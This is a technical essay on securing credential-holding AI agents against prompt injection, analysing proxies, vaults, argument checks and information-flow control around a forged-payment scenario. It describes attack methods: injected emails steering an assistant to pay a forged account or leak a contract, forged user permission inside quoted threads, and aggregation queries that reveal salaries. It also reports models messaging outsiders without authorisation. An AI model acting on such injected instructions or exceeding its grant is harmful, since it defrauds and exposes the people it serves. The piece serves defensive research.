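The simplest way for the secret to leak is through a service that repeats what it receives. The proxy adds the key to the request, and the service includes the request's headers, with the key, in the reply that goes back to the agent. Debugging pages and error messages sometimes do this. OpenAI's hosted shell also uses placeholders, and most versions of its sample code attach a secret to requests to httpbin.org, one of the echo services in the Corvic tests, and ask the model to report what it sees. The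 model would see the secret unless the platform filters the reply. The secret is only a dummy value, and the Java version of the sample avoids the problem by requesting a page that returns only a status code.

A proxy can search replies for the secrets it added and remove them. Canyon Road advertises this feature for its product AgentSH. An exact search would probably miss a key that the service had encoded or split across two fields, so it is safer to block any service that echoes headers.

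Replacing placeholders in the body of a request creates a similar problem. Suppose the proxy did this for the bank, and the attacker's email told the assistant to put `placeholder-7c21` in the payment's reference line. The proxy would replace it with the real key, the bank would store the key as the reference, and the recipient could read it on their statement. Anthropic recommends limiting substitution to headers where possible, because agents often assemble the body from material they are working with, but its platform substitutes in both by default. OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Okta's researchers tested, now has a proxy that replaces placeholders in addresses and bodies too, though never for a secret with no allowed hosts.

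Redirects are a risk if the proxy follows them itself. A permitted service can redirect a request to another address, and the proxy might resend the request there with the real key attached. The proxy is safer if it returns the redirect to the program in the sandbox, which has only the placeholder, and checks the new host like any other.

In DNS rebinding, an attacker keeps the host name the same but changes the machine it leads to, often to reach a server inside the company's network. By default, LangChain's proxy for agent sandboxes refuses to connect to host names that lead to private addresses, with some exceptions. For the bank key, the proxy should also verify the bank's certificate on the second connection, since an impostor wouldn't have a valid one.

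An attacker can also have an account on a permitted host. A rule that allows `api.github.com` doesn't distinguish the company's GitHub account from a stranger's. An injected instruction could include the attacker's own GitHub token and have the agent use it to upload the company's files. The request goes to a permitted host, and a proxy that only looks for placeholders would let it through. If the proxy also replaced placeholders in request bodies, the agent could upload the placeholder and the attacker would receive the company's GitHub token.

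Overwriting the header, as Docker's proxy does, defeats this version of the attack because the upload then goes to the company's account. NVIDIA says its OpenShell sandbox similarly strips any credentials the agent supplies from requests to language models. If the company's own token permits it, the agent could still use that token to publish files. OpenAI therefore advises developers to permit only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data, but this advice is hard to follow for a site like GitHub.

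Login flows are the most common way for a secret to reach the sandbox. Many services require a client to exchange a long-lived secret for a temporary access token. If the agent's program does the exchange, the proxy protects the long-lived secret in the outgoing request, but the reply contains the new token. Anthropic states that this token "arrives in the sandbox unredacted", and the agent can then copy it like any other text. Anthropic advises doing the exchange outside the sandbox and storing the resulting token in the vault. Docker's proxy can handle the login for several coding agents, but a developer can turn that protection off, and a login inside the sandbox leaves the real token there.

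### A store of many secrets

A proxy that serves many agents needs access to all their secrets, so a break-in there could expose far more than a break-in at one sandbox. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, had a similar incident before such proxies were common. On 1 June 2024 it disclosed that it had detected unauthorized access to the secrets of Spaces, its service for running other people's applications, and advised affected users to replace theirs. As Kenney and colleagues point out, the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every secret, but users had to treat their credentials as exposed even if they had made no mistake themselves.

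The proxy's certificate authority also needs protection. An attacker who has its private key and can intercept the sandbox's traffic could impersonate any website to the sandbox. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* warns that the proxy's protection no longer holds if someone steals that key or hijacks the proxy's address.

Access to the store can also be wider than a developer expects. An earlier version of Anthropic's guide warned that vaults belong to a workspace, so anyone with an API key for the workspace had access to them. The platform never returns the values of the secrets, but a colleague with an API key might still be able to start an agent that used them.

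The sandbox often needs its own credential to use the proxy. 21st.dev gives it a short-lived token that works only at the proxy and only for certain vaults. A thief who copied this token could not read the bank key, but might be able to send payments through the proxy from another computer until the token expired. The operator can prevent this by accepting the token only from the sandbox's network connection.

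### Copying a secret and using it

Anthropic moved tokens out of the sandbox where Claude's code runs because an attacker who obtained them could start new, unrestricted sessions elsewhere. Narrower tokens would have reduced the damage, but Anthropic argues that this approach relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that the assumption gets weaker as the model gets smarter. This is a good argument for keeping tokens out of reach, but a smarter model can also do more with the requests that a proxy will authenticate, so narrow permissions are still necessary.

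A well-configured proxy can let the assistant use the bank key while preventing an attacker from copying it. As with a signing key held in hardware, the attacker can use the key only by steering the assistant, and loses access when the company shuts the sandbox down. Deleting the stored key may not be enough to end that access. OpenAI warns that deletion doesn't stop a running session or cancel the key at the service that issued it.

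Until the company acts, the proxy will add the key to a payment whether the money goes to the supplier's account or a forged one. Because the proxy has already decrypted the request, it could check the amount and the payee before adding the key. Kenney and colleagues recommend making such checks outside the model, but a proxy that compares only the host name doesn't make them.

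## Misuse of access the agent legitimately holds

Narrow tokens, bound keys, vaults and proxies can all let through a payment of 1,240 euros to a forged account. The reason is the same each time, and it can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. A service accepts or refuses a request on the basis of the token, the proof of possession and the request itself.
2. Whoever steers the model can have the runtime send any request within the grant, correctly authenticated.
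3. Some harmful requests within the grant look exactly like requests the user wants.

If these premises are all true, no scope, key or vault can block the harmful requests without also blocking some wanted ones. The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about them. Researchers have tried to make each premise less true by giving the checks more information, making models harder to steer, and narrowing permissions until few harmful requests look legitimate.

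### The attack with all three defences in place

Suppose the company has set up the invoice assistant carefully. Its bank token works only at the bank, expires after five minutes and permits one payment of up to 1,240 euros. The token contains the thumbprint of a key held by a separate signing process, and the bank requires a fresh nonce in every proof of possession. A credential proxy holds the mail token, which allows reading and sending mail. A vault gives the runtime a 15-minute login to the accounting system so the assistant can mark the invoice as paid, and the vault's policy allows the runtime nothing else.

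| What the attacker's email gets the assistant to try | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy the bank token for use on the attacker's computer | Fails, because the attacker can't produce the proof that the bank requires |
| Send the mail token to the attacker's server | Fails, because the proxy adds the token only for the mail provider |
| Fetch the payroll password | Fails, because the vault's policy doesn't allow it |
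| Pay a stranger 50,000 euros | Fails, because the bank compares the amount with the token's limit |
| Pay 1,240 euros a second time | Fails, because the token permits one payment |
| Approve the "billing portal" on a consent screen | Succeeds, unless the mail provider checks approvals against the user's task |
| Pay 1,240 euros to the account number in the attacker's email | Succeeds |
| Email a customer contract to the attacker | Succeeds |

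The forged payment succeeds without any control failing. The attacker's email says that the supplier has changed banks, and the assistant requests a payment to the new account. The bank finds a valid signature, the right audience, an unexpired token and an amount within the limit, so it pays.

To get the contract, the attacker might write that the supplier's accounts department needs a signed copy to match the payment. The assistant finds the contract in the mailbox and attaches it to a message. The mail provider receives a request to send mail, with a token that permits it. The company could limit the token to the supplier's address, which would stop a message to a stranger, but not one to an attacker who had broken into the supplier's mailbox and was writing from there.

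### Exact values and who supplies them

If a token permits only one payment to one named account, an attacker can choose almost nothing at the bank. But somebody has to know the account number and supply it before the authorization server issues the token.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) classify tasks by how much of each can be known in advance. They call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls would solve it whatever the agent finds in the data. Paying a particular invoice is data independent because the agent always finds the email, extracts the account number and pays. Checking the mailbox for a meeting request, and adding it to the calendar if there is one, is data dependent.

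Costa and colleagues classified about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as data dependent, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. An authorization server can't determine in advance which operations the agent will need for a data-dependent task, whereas for the invoice only the account number is missing.

The company's supplier records can provide that account number if the company has paid the supplier before. When a supplier is new or has really changed banks, the number has to come from the supplier, and the company needs a separate way to confirm it. Exact permissions do weaken the argument in the case of routine payments, but only because somebody checked the account number earlier.

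### Checking the arguments of each call

A company doesn't have to wait for its bank to offer finer tokens, because it can compare values at its own enforcement point. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, whose audit found that common agent frameworks lack such a check by default, also describes a program that adds one. The program, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools and applies these tests in order:

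```
tool        Is this tool in the company's policy?
arguments   Is every restricted value on its list of allowed values?
amount      Is it an ordinary number from zero up to the ceiling?
repetition  Did trusted software supply a key to prevent duplicates?
```

ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a test or causes an error. No language model takes part in the decision.

One demonstration used a fixed tool call, in place of a compromised model's output, that would change a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain's standard code ran the call against a simulated merchant system, but ScopeGate refused it because the policy listed only `acct_MERCHANT_001`.

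ScopeGate also refused 48 calls designed to evade its checks, for example with lookalike letters or hidden characters. An earlier version had let one of these calls through because its amount was NaN ("not a number"), and the test "is the amount above the ceiling?" is false for NaN. In another test, a language model had 40 rounds to find a way through and saw the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls.

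One person wrote both the program and the tests, so the figures mainly confirm that comparing a value with a list works. The paper's more important contribution is its rule that no part of the policy, including this list, may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even if the model produced it before the task began. An assistant that added new suppliers to the list after reading their emails would break this rule, and ScopeGate would then approve an attacker's account added that way.

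With a properly maintained list, ScopeGate would stop the forged payment, but it would also refuse payments to the supplier's genuine new account until someone updated the list. The contract is harder to protect this way, because nobody can list in advance every text and attachment that an assistant may send.

### Tracking where a value came from

Information-flow control records where each value came from and, in some systems, who may receive it. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, apply the technique to agents.

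CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, divides the work between two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains, a planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

```
email   = find_email("invoice from Example Supplier")
account = extract(email, "account number")
pay(account, 1240.00)
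send_email("billing@supplier.example", "Your invoice is paid.")
```

The planning model writes the program before any software opens the mailbox. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs it. To run the second line, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which reads the email but has no tools. The interpreter stores the model's answer in a variable and labels the variable with the answer's source.

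An instruction in the email to send the attacker a contract now has no effect, because no line of the program attaches a contract. The attacker can still influence the value of `account`. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the value's label, which shows that it came from an email, and can refuse or ask the user.

FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which a model picks one step at a time. It labels data as trusted or untrusted, and also by who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES shows the model a variable name instead. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. If the model opens the variable, FIDES treats the whole conversation as untrusted from then on and refuses consequential actions such as payments.

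The main model can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer leaves very little room for an attacker's instructions, so a policy can let the main model see it.

Whether FIDES stops the forged payment depends on the policy. One example policy checks only whether trusted inputs led the model to make the call. It allows the payment because the user asked for it, even though the variable contains the attacker's account number. A stricter policy also requires the payee to be trusted. It blocks payment to the forged account, but also to the supplier's real account if that number comes from the same mailbox.

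Labels work better for the contract. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, so the software could block the agent from forwarding the contract to anyone else. But it would also block the agent from sending the contract to the company's new lawyer, unless someone changed the label.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. The labels favoured the defence because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing which fields attackers will use.

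The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The middle column is for an agent that applies the policies but doesn't hide text in variables.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
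| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding the text recovers part of the loss in every area except travel, but banking and Slack still lose about 46 percentage points each. Some failures occurred because GPT-4o mixed up variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says. The policy forbids this, so a better model couldn't complete those tasks either.

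Estimates of CaMeL's overhead vary. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes its own way to authorise tool calls, found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences, partly because CaMeL has to write whole programs.

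Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks alone and got a much worse result. With its policy checks off, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the tasks using GPT-5.2 and 70.8% using MiMo-v2.5, but turning the checks on reduced this to 37.5% for both models. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4o, so this also suggests that better models alone won't eliminate the drop in completed tasks.

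Garby and colleagues then sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, such as a transfer during a task that only summarises transactions. Writing the plan before reading any untrusted text generally defeats these attacks without checking labels. In the other 47, which include the forged payment, the plan could already include the kind of action the attacker wanted.

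One of the 97 tasks, in banking, asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, CaMeL's planning model unexpectedly twice wrote a program that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call. This let the attacker choose the actions, even though the planning model had never read the file.

Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that keeps its label checks on but allows exceptions. When the planning model writes the program, it can allow a payment to use a particular untrusted value. Randori with GPT-5.2 completed 75% of the banking tasks, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models.

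In both successful attacks, the user asked the agent to make a payment by following a file's instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with another payment request. GPT-5.2 faced this combination three times and the attack worked twice, a much higher rate than 2 in 1,296. Randori blocked the attack when the researchers prohibited exceptions, but it then completed fewer tasks, for example 62.5% instead of 75% with Qwen3.7-plus.

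Garby and colleagues argue that information-flow control can't solve this case, because someone would have to judge from the meaning of the text whether the request was suspicious. They note that CaMeL's own evaluation included a successful attack of the same type, which the system's creators excluded from the threats it was meant to stop. An assistant that takes the supplier's account number from an email faces much the same problem.

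### Gaps in the tracking

Label checks depend on correct labels. Systems usually treat the user's message as trusted, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that the user may have pasted in text from elsewhere. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets to label untrusted data leaves a gap in the checks.

Labels can also be lost when one agent passes text to another. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), an attacker plants an instruction in a database. The agent that queries the database and the main agent both treat it as untrusted data. But when the instruction reaches an email agent as part of a request, that agent's planning model reads it as an instruction to follow and sends private information to the attacker. The invoice assistant could cause the same problem by copying text from the attacker's email into its request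 to a payment agent.

Some attacks don't need the agent to act. The agent might falsely report that the supplier has changed banks, and the user might then make the payment. CaMeL's threat model explicitly excludes attacks that only change the text a user reads.

Narisetty and colleagues also question the evidence for this class of defences. Most results come from fixed sets of attacks, written without knowledge of the defence. Earlier defences, which tried to detect injections or train models to ignore them, had also looked strong on such tests. When other researchers let attackers adapt to 12 of them, most failed more than 90% of the time.

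Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. The attack presented the harmful action as a routine, pre-approved step so that the model would change the rules to permit it. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases against an undefended agent. With Progent, the ordinary attack succeeded in 4.2% of cases and the adaptive one in 2.6%. However, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

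The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the adaptive wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools of this kind, and the paper hasn't been peer-reviewed. They did not test an attack that used only actions the agent was already allowed to take, which they plan to study next, so the result provides little evidence about the forged payment.

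### How often models still follow injected text

If models never followed an attacker's instructions, the runtime would authenticate fewer harmful requests. Models have become more resistant, and Anthropic reports an attack success rate of only 0.09% for its latest models, based on a test by an outside firm. But an attacker can send the same email to many companies. If that rate applied to each, an attacker who reached 10,000 assistants could expect about nine successes.

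Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding environments. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would be about 99%, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

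Cheaper models tend to be worse at resisting injections, yet a company that processes thousands of invoices has a reason to choose one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* cites a test of 27 models with injections that presented a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task. The 12 models built for low cost attempted the action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Individual rates ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

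These tests mostly use text that tells the agent to do something it shouldn't. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tried to make a forbidden action look permitted. The user asked an assistant only to summarise emails, and the attacker tried to get it to send a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both the attacker and the assistant, and the attacker could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three attempts.

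The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. Its first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted email thread, which the assistant then treated as the user's own permission. The best emails also worked on models they weren't written for, with success rates of 63.3% on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

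The attacker knew the assistant's standing instructions, which let the assistant take actions it judged the user had authorised. A stricter assistant would probably have resisted more often. But the experiment shows that a low failure rate on known attacks can rise sharply when the attacker invents a plausible story.

Detectors weren't much help. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Meta's two Prompt Guard detectors on pairs of emails that differed only in one clause, which in one version falsely claimed that the assistant had permission. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

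Training a model to resist injections made it worse at this task. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission. SecAlign, the same model with that training, replied to 88.2%. The researchers suggest that the training focused on the typical wording of attacks, which these emails avoided.

A model can't ignore every instruction it finds, because some are part of the task. *RAISED* (2026), a training method for injection resistance, gives the example of a website that tells the agent to enter a code from the user's inbox. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark that includes bill payments, has tasks that the agent can finish only by finding and following such instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that ignoring every instruction still wouldn't keep false values out of tool calls.

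Agents also exceed their authority without any attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave assistants emails with two requests, one that the user had authorised and one that required contacting an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrongly contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

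### When both cases look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that the weakness may persist however good models become. For example, the assistant could receive exactly the same email about a change of bank from a supplier who really has changed banks or from an attacker, and have no way to check which of them sent it.

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant pays after reading the email. Because it sees the same thing in both situations, *p* has to be the same in both:

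```
chance of paying the attacker        = p
chance of not paying the supplier    = 1 - p
sum of the two                       = 1
```

If an assistant can't distinguish forged payment requests from genuine ones and pays 10% of them, it will pay 10% of the forgeries and reject 90% of the genuine requests. These two error rates add up to 100% however often it pays. Better reasoning can't reduce that total, because it adds no evidence. The same is true of a bank or a policy program that has no more information than the assistant.

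As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say, whether such a pair of situations exists depends on what the agent can verify. The proof doesn't show that one always exists. A digital signature from the supplier, or a phone call to a number from an old contract, would let the agent tell the two cases apart. The "always" in the paper's title therefore depends on a prediction that agents will keep meeting claims they can't verify. This seems likely for an assistant that deals with strangers, but a company can do a lot to prevent it for payments to known suppliers.

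### Permitted requests that add up

Checking each call separately can also miss harm that several calls cause together. Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for authorising what agents do. They identify enforcement at the moment of each call and limits on aggregation as the two main gaps in current systems.

Suppose the company's payroll system never reveals one person's salary, but tells the assistant the total for any group of five or more. An attacker's email gets the assistant to ask two questions:

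```
finance team, all 6 people             342,000 euros
finance team without the manager (5)   258,000 euros
difference                              84,000 euros
```

The system permits both questions, and the difference between the answers is the manager's salary. With five more questions, each leaving out a different colleague, the assistant would have all six salaries. A bound token or a short-lived login would not prevent this, because every request is genuine.

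Tracking the source of the data may not help either. If both totals carry a label that allows the assistant's user to read them, the difference between them carries that label too. The payroll system would have to keep a record of its earlier answers and block any query that would single out one person. It would then also block some harmless queries, depending on what the user had asked before.

Payments add up in the same way when a token limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments. A daily limit of 5,000 euros would stop the assistant after four payments of 1,240 euros. Running totals are easier to keep for money than for information, because money has an obvious unit and the bank already counts it.

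Delegation makes aggregation harder to detect. The assistant could give each payroll question to a different sub-agent, with a token that permits only that question. Each token would be as narrow as those from the broker that Dantuluri and Sundi built, but the assistant would still receive both answers. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping two records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where information came from and where it can go. The first would include the narrow tokens, but only the second would show that both totals reached the assistant.

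### Whether a bounded loss is enough

One could argue that credential defences are secondary, because an attacker who can steer the agent doesn't need its keys, and a token can't show whether an account number is genuine. Narisetty and colleagues consider checks on an agent's actions the most promising foundation, although they admit that nobody has shown how well these checks withstand a serious adaptive attacker. By that argument, a company that already keeps its keys away from the agent would gain more from a list of verified payees than from DPoP.

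The opposing view is that access control has never guaranteed that people with legitimate access decide well. An accounts clerk can also be fooled by a fake letter about a supplier's new bank details. Companies still let clerks pay invoices, but they limit the amounts, keep records and have a second person approve large payments. By this standard the careful setup does well, because the attacker gets only a single payment of 1,240 euros from the bank instead of whatever a permanent key could move.

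Thousands of assistants may run on the same model, so an email that fools one has a good chance of fooling others, whereas clerks at different companies vary in what they believe. Each company might lose only 1,240 euros, but the attacker could collect from many of them.

The other checks depend on credential defences, which is another reason not to call those defences secondary. ScopeGate protects a payment only if every payment has to pass through it. An assistant that could read the bank's key could send its own request straight to the bank, so the list of payees restricts the assistant only if the company keeps the key out of its reach.

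The case for a bounded loss is strongest for payments, where the company can set the maximum in advance and may recover the money. It is weaker for the mailbox, because nobody can set a limit in euros on the loss from disclosing a customer contract, and the company can't get the contract back once the assistant has sent it.
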